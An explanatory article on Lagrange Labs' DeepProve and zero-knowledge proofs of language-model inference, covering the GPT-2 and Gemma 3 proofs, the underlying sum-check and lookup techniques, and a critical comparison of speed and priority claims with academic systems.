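# Lagrange Labs' DeepProve: the GPT-2 inference proof and the path to larger language models

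## Proofs of inference before August 2025

DeepProve is software from Lagrange Labs that makes proofs of inference, which are short cryptographic certificates that a given output came from running a particular neural network on a given input. In August 2025 Lagrange announced such a proof for GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and called it a first for language models. The work belongs to zero-knowledge machine learning (zkML), a field that builds proofs for both running and training models.

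Most people use large models through a company's servers and can't see how their answers are produced. Qu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *zkGPT*, point out that a provider can cut its costs by secretly using a smaller model than the one it advertises, and that many users suspected OpenAI of doing this when GPT-4's answers seemed to get worse. Customers can't tell whether this is happening, because providers treat the model's weights as trade secrets. With a proof of inference, a provider could give customers evidence they can check without revealing the weights.

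### What the certificate covers

The prover runs the model and makes the proof, and the verifier checks it. Before any prompt arrives, the prover publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a short fingerprint that prevents anyone from changing them later. In *zkLLM*, Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) took 986 seconds to make an 11-megabyte commitment to Llama-2-13B, a Meta model with 13 billion parameters. A provider makes the commitment once per model and reuses it for every customer.

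The proof then shows that *y* = *f*(*x*, *w*), meaning that the publicly known architecture *f* produces the output *y* from the input *x* and the committed weights *w*. A prover who used other weights or edited the output afterwards would fail the check except with negligible probability. A separate property, zero-knowledge, means that the proof reveals nothing about the private data behind it, here the weights. A proof can be convincing without this property, which may be enough for a model with public weights, such as GPT-2.

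A valid proof shows that the model was run correctly, not that its answer is true, safe or good. If a correctly run model invents a court case, the proof is still valid. *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026) also excludes training and attacks on the model itself, such as poisoned data, from its scope. The customer learns that the model behind a certain commitment produced the answer, but needs some other reason, such as an audit or published weights, to believe that this is the advertised model. *ZKML* (Chen, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues, 2024) notes that the arithmetic inside the proof has to match the model's real computation, but gives no formal proof that its own arithmetic does.

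### GPT-2 as arithmetic

GPT-2 small, the version discussed here, has about 124 million parameters and 12 identically structured blocks. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of 768 numbers, a length called the model's width. Inside a block, attention lets each token use information from the ones before it. The model computes three matrices from the token lists, called queries *Q*, keys *K* and values *V*, and combines them as softmax(*QK*ᵀ/√*d*)*V*, where *d* is the length of each query. Softmax turns a row of scores *z* into positive weights that add up to one, with the *i*-th weight equal to e^(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ).

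The rest of the block widens each list to 3,072 numbers, applies a smooth function called GELU to each number, and narrows the list back to 768. Layer normalization comes before each of the block's two stages. It subtracts the list's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and shift. After the last block, the model scores every token in its vocabulary, and a selection rule chooses the next token. The simplest rule picks the token with the highest score. The program appends that token to the text and starts again, so an answer of 100 tokens takes 100 rounds.

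Most of the computation in GPT-2 is matrix multiplication. Each of its twelve blocks has four large weight matrices, which measure 768 × 2,304, 768 × 768, 768 × 3,072 and 3,072 × 768. They contain about 7.1 million weights per block, or 85 million in total. Nearly all the other weights are in the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers.

Proof systems calculate in a finite field, here the whole numbers modulo a large prime, where addition and multiplication are exact. A matrix product uses only these operations, so it carries over directly, and checking it takes much less computation than redoing it. The usual tool is the sum-check protocol, which reduces a claim about a very large sum to a check at one random point. To check a prover's claim that *C* = *AB*, both parties treat each matrix as a polynomial that agrees with it at every entry. The verifier picks a random point (*r*, *s*),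 which reduces the claim to a single sum, *C*(*r*, *s*) = Σₖ *A*(*r*, *k*)·*B*(*k*, *s*). Over a few rounds, the protocol reduces that sum to one value of *A* and one of *B*, which the verifier can compare with the commitments. One wrong entry in *C* changes its polynomial almost everywhere, so the verifier will almost certainly reject a false product.

Weights are normally floating-point numbers, which a finite field doesn't contain. The prover therefore works with a quantized model, in which an integer *q* and a shared scale *S* represent each number *x* ≈ *Sq*. Products come out at the wrong scale, so the system has to rescale and round after multiplying. The proof therefore covers the quantized model, not the original, but the two have similar perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Sun and colleagues' Llama-2-13B went from 6.520 to 6.528, and Qu and colleagues' GPT-2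 went from 29.3 to 29.5 on a standard set of Wikipedia articles.

Softmax is hard to compute in a finite field because it needs exponentials and rounded division. Dividing 7 by 2 modulo a prime gives another whole number, not an approximation of 3.5. Even "larger than" has no natural meaning in the field. The usual solution is a lookup argument, which proves that every input-output pair in a computation appears in an agreed table. This works well for GELU, which takes one number and returns one, so a 16-bit input needs a table of only 65,536 rows. Softmax takes a whole row of scores at once, and Qu and colleagues calculate that a table for rows of 32 scores, at 16 bits each, would need 2⁵¹² entries.

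Designers instead split softmax into smaller operations. Sun and colleagues split each exponent into digits and use a small table for each digit. Qu and colleagues use one table for the exponential, and for division they have the prover supply the answer, *z*. If scale factors are ignored, *z* is the rounded value of *x*/*y* exactly when *y*(2*z* − 1) ≤ 2*x* < *y*(2*z* + 1). Checking this takes some multiplication and a proof that certain numbers lie in a given range, which is far less work than simulating long division in the field.

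### Lagrange Labs and the launch of DeepProve

Lagrange Labs sells proofs, which a network of independent operators generates to order. The network is organized through EigenLayer, a service on the Ethereum blockchain. By September 2025 the company had raised $21.5 million from investors including Founders Fund and 1kx. It launched a token, LA, in July 2025. Customers can pay in other currencies, but the operators receive LA, and the network supplements their pay with new tokens equal to 4% of the supply each year. Demand for proofs therefore increases demand for the token, which is one reason to look closely at the company's performance figures.

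The company launched DeepProve in March 2025, and Lagrange (2025) described the procedure that May. In a one-time setup, a developer exports a trained network in ONNX, a common file format, and the software quantizes it and generates the proving and verifying keys. For each input, DeepProve runs the model and records the trace, which contains all the intermediate values. It proves each operation from the trace, using sum-check for the linear steps and lookups for the rest, and combines the pieces into one proof. The verifier needs the input, the output, the commitment and a key to check the proof.

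At this stage the software handled simple networks. SourcePulse's *deep-prove*, a digest of the code repository, lists multilayer perceptrons, which are stacks of matrix multiplications and nonlinear functions, and convolutional networks, which are mostly used for images. Support for transformers, the family GPT-2 belongs to, came only with the GPT-2 work, according to Lagrange's *Engineering Updates*.

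The publicity focused on speedups of 158, 671 and 1,000 times. Only the 158-times figure has a clear origin. It compares DeepProve's proving time with that of EZKL, an older general-purpose tool, on a convolutional network of 264,000 parameters. GPT-2 small is about 470 times that size. On a plain network of 4 million parameters, DeepProve was 54 times faster than EZKL. Lagrange claims in *DeepProve*, a page of product documentation, that the advantage grows with model size. The smaller speedup on the larger network seems to conflict with that claim, although the two networks also differ in kind.

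Lagrange also advertised proving "up to" 1,000 times faster and verification up to 671 times faster. The May post compares these speeds with a "baseline" and the documentation compares them with "existing zkML solutions", but neither page names a model or a size. Lagrange was already using both figures in May 2025, before DeepProve could prove a transformer, so none of the three speedups concerned a language model. Hishon-Rezaizadeh (2025), Lagrange's chief executive, advertised the 158-times figure without a model size in the conference talk *Optimising AI Verifiability with zkML Proofs*. Later press releases put that figure next to Google's Gemma 3 and the 671-times figure next to timings for language models.

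EZKL was also a weak baseline by then. *ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) reports that EZKL needed 966 seconds for a toy language model with a million parameters, while the ZKML system took 159 seconds per token on GPT-2. The gap is wide, although Chen and Kang are not neutral, since they helped build ZKML.

### Language-model proofs up to July 2025

The better comparison for a GPT-2 proof is the academic work, which had moved on to transformers more than a year earlier. These are the main results as the systems' builders reported them.

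| System | Model | Input | Hardware | Proving | Verification | Proof size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZKML, April 2024 | Distilled GPT-2, 81.3M parameters | Fixed length | 128 virtual CPUs, 1 TB memory | 3,652 s | 18.7 s | 28 kB |
| zkLLM, April 2024 | Llama-2-13B | 2,048 tokens | One Nvidia A100 GPU | 803 s | 3.95 s | 188 kB |
| zkGPT, June 2025 | GPT-2 | 32 tokens | 16-core CPU, 200 GB memory | 21.8 s | 0.35 s | 101 kB |
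| ZKTorch, July 2025 | GPT-2 | – | 64 CPU threads, 4 TB memory | 599 s | 12 s | – |
| ZKTorch, July 2025 | Llama-2-7B | 1 token | 64 CPU threads, 4 TB memory | 2,645.5 s | 100 s | 22.9 MB |

The times are not directly comparable because the hardware and the amount of text differ so much. The scope of each proof matters at least as much.

ZKML is a compiler that translates TensorFlow models into circuits for halo2, a general-purpose proof system, and searches for the most efficient layout. The largest model Chen and colleagues could prove in a terabyte of memory was a distilled GPT-2, a smaller network that imitates the original. The compiler did not support variable-length loops, so the user had to fix the length of the input in advance. The model's exact size is unclear, because the ZKTorch paper gives ZKML's GPT-2 117 million parameters, close to the full version, but the same operation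 count that the ZKML paper gives for the distilled one. Sun and colleagues credited ZKML with the first verifiable inference for GPT-2.

Their own zkLLM handled much larger models, mainly because they wrote it for GPUs. The 803 seconds for Llama-2-13B exclude the one-time commitment. OPT-125M, a Meta model about as big as GPT-2 small, took 73.9 seconds at the same 2,048 tokens. Qu and colleagues later ran zkLLM on GPT-2 for comparison and measured 15.8 seconds on an A100.

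Researchers disagree about how much of a model's inference zkLLM proves. Sun and colleagues wrote that the proof covers the "entire inference process". Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *DeepProve*, describe it as confined to specific components such as softmax, but many of them work for Lagrange, and their paper claims to present the first full system. Sun and colleagues tested zkLLM on 2,048-token samples from C4, a collection of web text, so the timings are for processing existing text. They give little indication of how long it would take to prove an answer that the model writes token by token.

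zkGPT is the result closest to Lagrange's later announcement in both date and model. Qu and colleagues posted it on June 24, 2025, and presented it at the USENIX Security conference that August. They measured ZKML at 4,026 seconds on GPT-2, 185 times their own figure. They put the lead down mainly to the underlying proof system, which builds on sum-check and avoids the costly Fourier transforms that halo2 needs. Even without further optimizations their design took 52.3 seconds on 32 threads and 319.6 on one. Two refinements helped bring the time down to 21.8 seconds. One merges neighbouring rounding steps, because each rounding needs an expensive range check. The other makes use of the trace: once the prover has every intermediate value, it need not prove the layers in the order in which the model ran them, and many processor threads can work at once.

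The zkGPT proof is fairly narrow in scope. It takes the token lists as public input, so it does not cover the conversion of text into tokens. Qu and colleagues write that zero-knowledge "can be incorporated" with a known masking technique. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) notes that the system does not yet handle long answers. Gailly and colleagues more harshly call zkGPT a partial proof of concept for a single token. The survey carries more weight here because it has no rival system to promote, but the two sources agree about the limit on length.

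ZKTorch was designed to cover a wide range of models and supports 61 types of layer, enough for every model in the edge category of MLPerf, an industry benchmark for running AI models. It folds the many small proofs for those layers into a compact one. On GPT-2 it was six times faster than ZKML on the same server, but much slower than the system Qu and colleagues had reported a month earlier on a smaller machine. ZKTorch also proved GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, in 1,398 seconds for an input of two tokens. Llama-2-7B took it 44 minutes for one token, while zkLLM had needed about ten minutes for 2,048 tokens on a GPU.

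## August 2025: the GPT-2 proof and how it works

Lagrange describes the August 2025 GPT-2 proof in its engineering updates as the result of extending DeepProve to "full inference proofs for transformer-based large language models". The early runs covered ten tokens, on the same hardware the company later used for 1,024. In a June 2026 press release, Lagrange dated the "first full-LLM proof" to August 2025 and counted twelve months of production since then, although only ten had passed.

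*The zkML Singularity*, Fernandez's article for the blockchain consultancy Extropy.IO, calls the system DeepProve-1 and describes it as the first "production-ready" one to prove a full GPT-2 inference. "Production-ready" was an overstatement, since ten tokens is seven or eight English words.

### The claim to be first

Others had proved a language model's inference before Lagrange. Chen and colleagues had proved a distilled GPT-2 more than a year earlier, Sun and colleagues had reached 13 billion parameters with zkLLM, and Qu and colleagues had published a GPT-2 proof in June 2025, claiming the first practical design for language models. Qu and colleagues compared their system with one by Lu and colleagues that needed 112.3 seconds for GPT-2, though its prover and verifier had to exchange 2.24 GB of data. A preprint from the first half of 2025 reported 150 seconds per token for Llama-3 8B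 on one processor core but, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*, did not describe the experimental setup.

In their 2026 paper, Gailly and colleagues claim more narrowly that DeepProve is the first efficient system to verify all the generated tokens of an answer. In that context, they describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and say that zkLLM covers only components such as softmax.

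The remark about zkGPT is partly fair. Qu and colleagues prove one forward pass, meaning one run of a text through all the blocks. Their text has 32 tokens, and the pass adds only one more. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) makes the same distinction, classing zkLLM and zkGPT as proofs of single passes and DeepProve as a proof of whole answers. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because GPT-2 scores possible next tokens at every position, so one pass over a finished text contains what a verifier needs to check every token in it.

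The remark about zkLLM is harder to defend. Xia and colleagues treat zkLLM as proving a complete forward pass, and *Sable* (Solberg, 2026), a paper on a rival system, also credits it with proving models of up to 13 billion parameters.

DeepProve covers more than zkGPT at both ends of the model. zkGPT starts from the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, while DeepProve, according to Lagrange's June 2026 README, proves everything from embedding the tokens to choosing the next one. Lagrange may therefore have been the first to prove GPT-2 from input tokens to output tokens. However, the README describes the 2026 version, and it is unclear how much of this the ten-token runs already covered.

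The same caution applies to the proof's inner workings. Fernandez's account of the August 2025 version is the closest, but it is secondhand. More precise descriptions come from researchers who worked with the code in autumn 2026. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) built on it a scheme that reduces computation by proving only a random sample of a model's layers. In *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference*, Wong, Ciampi and Sarkar (2026) counted its operations on GPT-2 while designing a blockchain that rewards useful AI work. Lagrange had described the basic design in May 2025, before either version.

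### Sum-check on a small matrix product

The polynomial that stands in for each matrix in sum-check is its multilinear extension, the only one that has degree at most one in each variable and matches the matrix at every entry. Take *A* with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), and number the rows and columns 0 and 1. The extensions are

*A*(*x*, *k*) = 1 + 2*x* + *k*

*B*(*k*, *y*) = 5 + 2*k* + *y*

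Setting *x* = 1 and *k* = 0 in the first gives 3, the lower left entry of *A*. The product *C* = *AB* has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), and its extension is *C*(*x*, *y*) = 19 + 24*x* + 3*y* + 4*xy*.

Suppose the verifier randomly picks the point (2, 3). The claimed product gives *C*(2, 3) = 19 + 48 + 9 + 24 = 100. If the product is right, the identity *C*(*x*, *y*) = Σₖ *A*(*x*, *k*)·*B*(*k*, *y*) must give the same number. At (2, 3), *A*(2, *k*) = 5 + *k* and *B*(*k*, 3) = 8 + 2*k*, so the sum is 5 × 8 + 6 × 10 = 100.

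The verifier could add two terms itself, but a real matrix has hundreds, so the prover sends the polynomial *g*(*k*) = (5 + *k*)(8 + 2*k*), which expands to 40 + 18*k* + 2*k*². The verifier checks that *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 40 + 60 = 100, picks a random value for *k*, say 4, and computes *g*(4) = 144. It then only has to confirm that *A*(2, 4) = 9 and *B*(4, 3) = 16, whose product is 144.

If the prover changes the entry 50 to 51, the extension of *C* gains the term *xy*. Its value at (2, 3) rises to 106, and the prover needs a false polynomial with *g*(0) + *g*(1) = 106. Two different quadratics agree at at most two points, so the false one will almost certainly give the wrong value at the verifier's random *k*. The 2026 code works in a field with about 2²⁵⁴ elements, which makes the chance of the change going undetected negligible.

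Larger matrices need one variable for each binary digit of the row and column numbers. Every dimension therefore has to be a power of two, so the prover pads GPT-2's width of 768 with zeros to reach 1,024. Each round of sum-check halves the number of terms, so a sum over 1,024 terms takes ten rounds. A hash of the proof so far supplies the random numbers, so no verifier has to be online to send them. This technique, the Fiat–Shamir transform, turns the exchange into a file that anyone can check later.

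Sum-check is cheap for the prover because it never works through the full product again. As *zkLLMPoT* (2026), a paper on proofs of training, explains, the prover first collapses each matrix at the random point into a single list, and then runs sum-check on the two lists. Collapsing a weight matrix takes the same effort however long the text is. For DeepProve on GPT-2, Wong and colleagues count

123,863,808 + 111,360*S* + 144*S*²

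multiply-and-add operations of this kind for a text of *S* tokens. The fixed term is close to the number of weights in the model. At ten tokens, it accounts for over 99% of the total, so this part of the proof costs far less per token on longer texts. Lookups and most other operations instead grow with the padded length of the text, which jumps from 32 to 64 when a 33rd token arrives.

### Lookups, GELU and rescaling

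For nonlinear steps DeepProve uses a lookup argument called LogUp, which rests on an equation between sums of fractions:

Σᵢ 1/(*X* − *a*ᵢ) = Σₜ *m*ₜ/(*X* − *t*)

The left side sums over the values *a*ᵢ that the computation used, and the right side sums over the table's entries *t*, where *m*ₜ is how many times the computation used *t*. If the table contains 0, 1, 2 and 3 and the computation used 1, 3 and 3, both sides are 1/(*X* − 1) + 2/(*X* − 3). At *X* = 5 they equal 5/4. In a finite field these fractions are exact, since dividing by a number means multiplying by its inverse.

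If the prover uses a 4, which isn't in the table, the left side gains the term 1/(*X* − 4). No choice of counts on the right can produce that term, so the two sides are different functions and will almost certainly differ at a random *X*. The prover has to commit to the counts before learning *X*, because otherwise it could pick counts that make the two sides equal at that one point.

A GPT-2 proof involves millions of these fractions. The prover adds them in pairs, using the rule *a*/*b* + *c*/*d* = (*ad* + *bc*)/(*bd*), until one fraction is left, and sum-check verifies each level of additions. This method applies GKR, a protocol by Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum that links sum-checks through the layers of a calculation. DeepProve's sum-check and GKR code comes from Ceno, an open-source project of the blockchain company Scroll.

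Modulo a prime *p*, LogUp misses a forbidden value *a* that appears exactly *p* times, because those appearances add *p*/(*X* − *a*), which is zero. Solberg's prime has only 31 bits, and a long text can need more lookups than the prime's value, so Sable splits the lookups into batches. With a 254-bit prime, the problem can't arise in practice.

For GELU, the prover merges each input *u* and output *v* into one number, *u* + *βv*, where *β* is random. It then looks that number up in a table of valid input-output pairs merged the same way. GPT-2 applies GELU 36,864 times per token across its twelve blocks, and all of these lookups can share one table. The README gives 12-bit quantization for GPT-2, so a table of every possible input would have 4,096 rows.

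Rescaling, also called requantization, needs both arithmetic and a lookup. To divide 1,000 by 256 and round to the nearest integer, the prover can add 128 and write the total as 1,128 = 4 × 256 + 104. The verifier checks this equation by ordinary arithmetic, and a lookup shows that the remainder, 104, lies between 0 and 255. Without the lookup, a dishonest prover could claim that the answer is 5, with a remainder of −152.

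### Softmax and layer normalization

According to Fernandez, the August 2025 version based its softmax on zkLLM's. That method removes the division by subtracting *s* = ln Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ) from each score *z*ᵢ, so each softmax weight is e^(*z*ᵢ − *s*). *VeriLoRA* (2025), a system for proving that a provider fine-tuned a model as promised, uses the same identity.

For the scores 2, 1 and 0, *s* is about 2.408, and the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The smallest weight is e^(−2.408). In units of 1/256, its exponent is about −616, and 616 = 2 × 256 + 6 × 16 + 8. The prover can look up e^(−2), e^(−6/16) and e^(−8/256) in three tables of 16 rows each and multiply the results, 0.135 × 0.687 × 0.969, to get 0.090. A single table for a 12-bit exponent would need 4,096 rows, and the saving grows quickly as the exponent gets more bits.

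The prover supplies *s*, and the verifier, which has no direct way to check a logarithm, checks the sum of the weights. Every weight shrinks as *s* rises, so only the correct *s* makes them add up to one. Rounding usually leaves the total slightly off, so the check has to allow a small error.

A similar approach works for layer normalization. Before the learned scale and shift, the normalized values add up to zero and their squares average one. For example, the list (1, 3, 5, 7) becomes roughly (−1.34, −0.45, 0.45, 1.34). A prover can supply the normalized values, and the verifier can test these properties without computing a square root. Lim and Yong found that the verifier in the 2026 code limits both the sum and the error in the magnitude.

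These tolerances matter for security because a dishonest prover could choose slightly wrong values within the limits. If two candidate tokens have nearly equal scores, a small shift might change which one is selected. Lim and Yong say they have not proved that every permitted set of values leads to the same output tokens, which leaves a gap in the security argument, though they don't demonstrate an attack. Solberg closes this gap in Sable by defining every operation so that exactly one output passes the check. This reduced accuracy somewhat, with perplexity 8.3% higher than the original model's on Qwen2.5-32B.

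### Attention heads and residual connections

Each GPT-2 block runs twelve attention heads in parallel, each on a slice of 64 numbers. Every head needs two matrix products, one with its keys and one with its values, so the full model has 288 of these products. Proving each one separately would be wasteful.

Fernandez reports that DeepProve-1 introduced a layer called ConcatMatMul for this purpose, which stacks the heads' matrices and multiplies them together. With *h* as the head's number, the relation is

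*C*(*h*, *x*, *y*) = Σₖ *A*(*h*, *x*, *k*)·*B*(*h*, *k*, *y*)

The verifier picks a random point for *h* as well as for *x* and *y*. This amounts to testing a random weighted combination of all twelve heads, so an error in any one of them will almost certainly show up. One sum-check then covers the query–key products of a whole block, and another covers the products with the values. Qu and colleagues had already stacked matrix products in a similar way. Both factors in these products come from the run itself rather than from fixed weight matrices, so the proof has to trace them back to earlier layers.

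The model also has branches called residual connections. Each block adds its input back to the result of attention, and does the same again after the GELU stage. These additions are easy to prove because the extension of a sum is the sum of the extensions: (*A* + *B*)(*u*) = *A*(*u*) + *B*(*u*). The prover states the two values and the verifier adds them, with no sum-check. Because the numbers are quantized, the result must also have the right scale for the next layer. In Fernandez's account, DeepProve-1 rescales after the addition and shares lookup tables between these steps.

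A branch also means two later steps use the same list of numbers, so the verifier has claims about that list at two different random points. Another sum-check can merge them into a claim at one point. According to Fernandez, supporting such graphs was a large part of the August 2025 work because earlier software had concentrated on convolutional networks whose layers mostly run in sequence.

The 2026 code can also split the model after each residual addition. Under Lim and Yong's formula, GPT-2's twelve blocks give 27 pieces, including separate ones for the embedding and the final scores. Neighbouring pieces share a commitment to the values that pass between them, so a prover can handle the pieces separately but cannot change those values.

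### From the chosen token back to the weights

The proof works backward through the model, starting with the chosen token, which should have the highest of 50,257 scores. A standard way to prove this is to subtract every score from the chosen token's score and use lookups to show that no difference is negative. Lim and Yong's setup always takes the top-scoring token, so the proof doesn't have to account for random sampling.

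From there, each step replaces a claim about a layer's output with claims about its input and its weights, if it has any. Sum-check does this for the matrix products and LogUp for the nonlinear steps, back through all twelve blocks to the embedding. The embedding picks one row of a table for each token. This can be written as multiplying the table by a matrix with one row per token, each containing a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. The verifier has the tokens, so it can evaluate that matrix itself, which leaves only a claim about the table.

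The verifier is left with claims that a weight matrix has a certain value at a certain random point, like *B*(4, 3) = 16 in the small example. It checks them using the commitments that the prover made before the run. Lim and Yong report that the commitments in the 2026 code use a scheme called HyperKZG over the elliptic curve BN254. Xia and colleagues note that sum-check systems can work with very different commitment schemes, so the August 2025 version may have used another one.

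HyperKZG builds on KZG, a commitment scheme for polynomials in one variable. The commitment to a polynomial *f* is a point on the curve that encodes *f*(*τ*), where *τ* is a number nobody should know. To show that *f*(*z*) = *v*, the prover commits to the quotient (*f*(*X*) − *v*)/(*X* − *z*). The division leaves no remainder only when *v* is the true value, and the verifier can test that relation on the curve without learning *τ*. HyperKZG extends this to many variables by repeatedly folding the polynomial's list of values in half.

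Anyone who learns *τ* can produce convincing proofs of false values. Real deployments therefore need public parameters from a ceremony in which many people contribute randomness and destroy their shares. Lim and Yong used the code's test routine, which generates the parameters on the local machine. They consider this adequate for measuring speed but not secure against whoever ran it.

Each opening also reveals a little about the weights. Lagrange describes DeepProve as a zero-knowledge system, but Lim and Yong's build adds no random masking to hide the opened values, and they don't claim that it is zero-knowledge. Solberg estimates that Sable, which also lacks masking, would reveal a model's secret weights after about 20,000 proofs.

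## September 2025 to June 2026: longer texts, Gemma 3 and the published system

After the ten-token runs, Lagrange extended the GPT-2 proof to 1,024 tokens, the longest text the model can handle. According to Lagrange's engineering updates, the longer runs used the same benchmark hardware. Proving a text a hundred times as long takes far less than a hundred times the work. Wong and colleagues count an increase from 125 million to 389 million operations for collapsing matrices, because the work for the weights is fixed. Attention grows much faster. With twelve heads in each of twelve blocks, the number of softmax weights rises from about 37,000 for ten tokens, padded to 16, to about 151 million for 1,024 tokens. The trace has to hold all of them, so memory was probably the main obstacle.

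The weights add a fixed amount of work to each proof, so a proving rate is also hard to interpret without a sequence length. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026), a quantization study that used DeepProve as its backend, found that going from 4 to 32 tokens raised GPT-2's proving time by only about 1.8 times. At 16 tokens, a proof took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads, or nine tokens per minute. Lagrange reports rates many times higher for longer texts.

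### What Gemma 3 required

On September 29, 2025, at a Google event in Singapore, Lagrange announced the "world's first" proof of inference for Gemma 3. The press release doesn't give the model's size. Gemma 3 is a family of open-weight models with up to 27 billion parameters, and the 2026 DeepProve paper measured the smallest, with 270 million. The Sequence's *Tiny Titan* describes this version as an ultra-compact model for edge devices and low-cost servers. It is about twice the size of GPT-2 small, so the advance was more in architecture than in scale.

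Lagrange's claim to be first is hard to check. Polyhedra's *Data-protective Proofs for Next-Generation AI* presents a proof of Gemma 3 made with zkPyTorch, a competing compiler that can also cover several tokens in one proof. The post is undated and gives no timings or model size.

Gemma 3 differs from GPT-2 in several ways that affect the proof. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values, which reduces the amount of data the model has to store while it writes. If all the heads share a single key matrix, the scores are

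*C*(*h*, *x*, *y*) = Σₖ *Q*(*h*, *x*, *k*)·*K*(*y*, *k*)

The keys *K* no longer depend on the head index *h*, so the proof needs a different layout from GPT-2's, where each head has its own keys.

Lagrange handled these products with a single "Einsum" layer. In Einsum, a common notation for such products, the programmer labels each dimension with a letter, here *hxk* and *yk* for the inputs and *hxy* for the output, and the program sums over any letter missing from the output. Ordinary matrix products, stacked heads and grouped queries all fit this pattern, so one general layer can replace several specialized ones. Sum-check suits it well because the verifier can pick random values for the output's letters and run the protocol over the rest.

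Root-mean-square normalization (RMSNorm) is simpler than GPT-2's layer normalization because it doesn't subtract the mean. It divides a list by the square root of its mean square, then applies a learned scale. The list (1, 3, 5, 7) has a mean square of 21, so dividing by the square root gives roughly (0.22, 0.65, 1.09, 1.53). Lim and Yong found that the verifier in the 2026 code checks only the magnitude of the result, not its sum. Gemma 3 has more normalization steps than GPT-2, however. Lagrange counts five or six per block, compared with two in GPT-2. A FlashInfer programming tutorial explains that some of them apply to the queries and keys just before the model compares them.

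The two models also handle word order differently. GPT-2 adds a learned list of numbers to each token according to its position. Gemma 3 uses rotary position embeddings, which rotate pairs of numbers inside each query and key by an angle *θ* that grows with the position:

(*a*, *b*) → (*a* cos *θ* − *b* sin *θ*, *a* sin *θ* + *b* cos *θ*)

When the model compares a query with a key, only the difference between their angles matters, so the score reflects how far apart the tokens are. The sines and cosines depend on the position, not the text, so both parties know them in advance and the proof only has to cover multiplication by known constants, addition and rescaling.

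Gemma 3 also alternates between layers that attend to the whole text and layers that attend only to a window of recent tokens, so the proof has to apply the right mask in each layer. The pattern is public, and the verifier can work it out alone.

Lagrange's summary of the Gemma work also lists a "distributed graph architecture", which spreads proving over several machines. Each machine can prove its own piece of the model and needs only enough memory for that piece. The model still has to run first to produce the trace.

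### One proof for a whole answer

The DeepProve paper appeared online in early June 2026, and CCS, a major computer security conference, accepted it for that year. Its central idea is to certify the finished answer instead of retracing how the model generated it.

Suppose a prompt has 12 tokens and the answer has 500. The provider first generates the answer as usual, one token per round. It then joins the prompt and the answer and runs the model once over the combined text, with the usual causal mask, which lets each token draw only on itself and the tokens before it. This pass scores every possible next token at each position. The proof shows that the pass is correct and that the top-scoring token at position 12 is the first token of the answer, the one at position 13 is the second, and so on up to position 511.

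This is enough because the mask makes the scores at position 12 depend only on the prompt, so they are the same scores from which the model chose its first token. If that token is right, the scores at position 13 are the ones from which the model chose the second, and so on to the end of the answer. A provider who replaces the fortieth token will fail the check at the position before it, even if all the later tokens follow naturally from the replacement.

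Proving each round separately would take 500 proofs, for texts of 12, 13 and eventually 511 tokens. Together they would cover about 131,000 positions, compared with 511 in the single pass, and each proof would have to process all the weights again. The collapsing work alone would be about 380 times as great by Wong and colleagues' formula. Services that run language models avoid this repetition by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens. A proof could use stored values too, but it would have to show that every round read the right ones, and Gailly and colleagues think this kind of memory check would take too much computation.

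Xia and colleagues point out that the single pass replaces many small proofs with one large one, which makes memory more of a constraint. The prover also has to show which score is highest at every position of the answer. For 500 tokens, this involves about 25 million scores in GPT-2 and 131 million in Gemma 3, whose vocabulary is five times as large. The customer receives no proof until the answer is complete.

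*zkAgent* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026) takes the same approach, using one proof for the whole transcript of an AI agent, and its first version appeared a few months before the DeepProve paper. According to Xia and colleagues, zkAgent needs about 0.30 seconds per generated token for GPT-2 at 512 tokens. This is about 200 tokens per minute, slightly above DeepProve's best single-machine rate, although the hardware differs. Whether Gailly and colleagues built the first efficient system for whole answers, as they claim, therefore depends on the definition of "efficient" and on whether Lagrange's unpublished work of 2025 counts.

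### Speed and accuracy

The paper and the repository's README give quite different proving rates. None of these runs used a GPU.

| Source | Hardware | Sequence length | GPT-2, tokens per minute | Gemma 3 270M, tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper, faster machine | Ryzen 9 desktop processor | Not stated (peak rate) | 174 | 86 |
| Paper, slower machine | 24-core EPYC server | 512 tokens for Gemma 3 | About 128 | 64 |
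| README | 24-core server, 504 GB memory | 512 tokens | 67 | 27 |

The README's rates correspond to 7.6 minutes for GPT-2 and 19 minutes for Gemma 3. Part of the gap comes from hardware, because the 174 and 86 in the paper's abstract are peak rates on the faster machine. The slower machine's rates can be calculated from the per-token times that Xia and colleagues list. Its rate for Gemma 3 is still more than twice the README's, although the setup is almost the same.

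The most likely reason for the difference is the time it takes to make the trace, which DeepProve measures separately from proving. When Xia and colleagues repeated the Gemma 3 run on a 24-core CPU setup, making the trace took 67% of the total time. At 64 tokens per minute, proving 512 tokens takes 8 minutes. If the README's 19 minutes include making the trace, that would account for the other 11 minutes, or 58% of the total. Lagrange doesn't explain the difference, and the README's figures may also come from an older version of the code.

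With several machines, Gailly and colleagues reached 1,855 tokens per minute, 10.7 times the best single-machine rate for GPT-2. The abstract gives neither the model nor the number of machines, so the figure doesn't show how efficiently the system splits work across machines.

The abstract also describes DeepProve as 20 to 60 times faster than the state of the art. Lagrange's README claims 10 to 30 times and names zkGPT as a baseline, at about 0.05 tokens per second. This is close to one token per 21.8 seconds, the time Qu and colleagues needed for a text of 32 tokens. The comparison therefore seems to count the whole 32-token text as one token for zkGPT, while DeepProve's rate counts every token in the sequence. If all 32 tokens count, zkGPT's rate is 88 tokens per minute. DeepProve's peak rate is then only twice as fast, and the README's rate of 67 tokens per minute is slower than zkGPT's.

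Counting one token makes sense for a customer who wants a long answer, since zkGPT as published would need a new proof for each token. But most of the advantage then comes from proving the whole sequence at once, and some comes from the longer text.

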